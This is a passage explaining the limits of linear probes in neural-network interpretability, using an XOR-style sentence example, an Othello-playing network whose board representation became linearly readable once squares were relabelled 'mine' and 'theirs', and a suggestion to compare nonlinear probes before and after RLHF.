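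Linear probes have a different weakness. Take the four ways of saying that one sibling taught the course and the other failed it. Let $a$ be 1 if "taught" comes before "failed" and −1 otherwise, and let $b$ be 1 if "I" comes before "my brother" and −1 otherwise. The user is the expert exactly when

$$a\,b=1$$

No weighted sum of $a$ and $b$ classifies all four sentences correctly, so a linear probe would do badly on a network that stored only those two numbers. If training made the network compute their product, the probe would classify every sentence correctly, even though the network had gained no information.

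In Garg's analysis of a network trained on moves in the board game Othello, a linear probe for whether each square was black, white or empty had an accuracy of 0.74, below the 0.80 of a baseline that ignored how discs change colour. When researchers changed the labels to "mine", "theirs" and "empty", a linear probe reached 0.99. The network already represented the information, but in a form that the original labels did not match.

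Researchers could also train a small nonlinear probe. If it performed equally well before and after RLHF while the linear probe improved, RLHF would have made existing information easier to read. A nonlinear probe can also learn to compute an answer that the model itself hasn't computed, so the wording baseline should use an equally powerful classifier.
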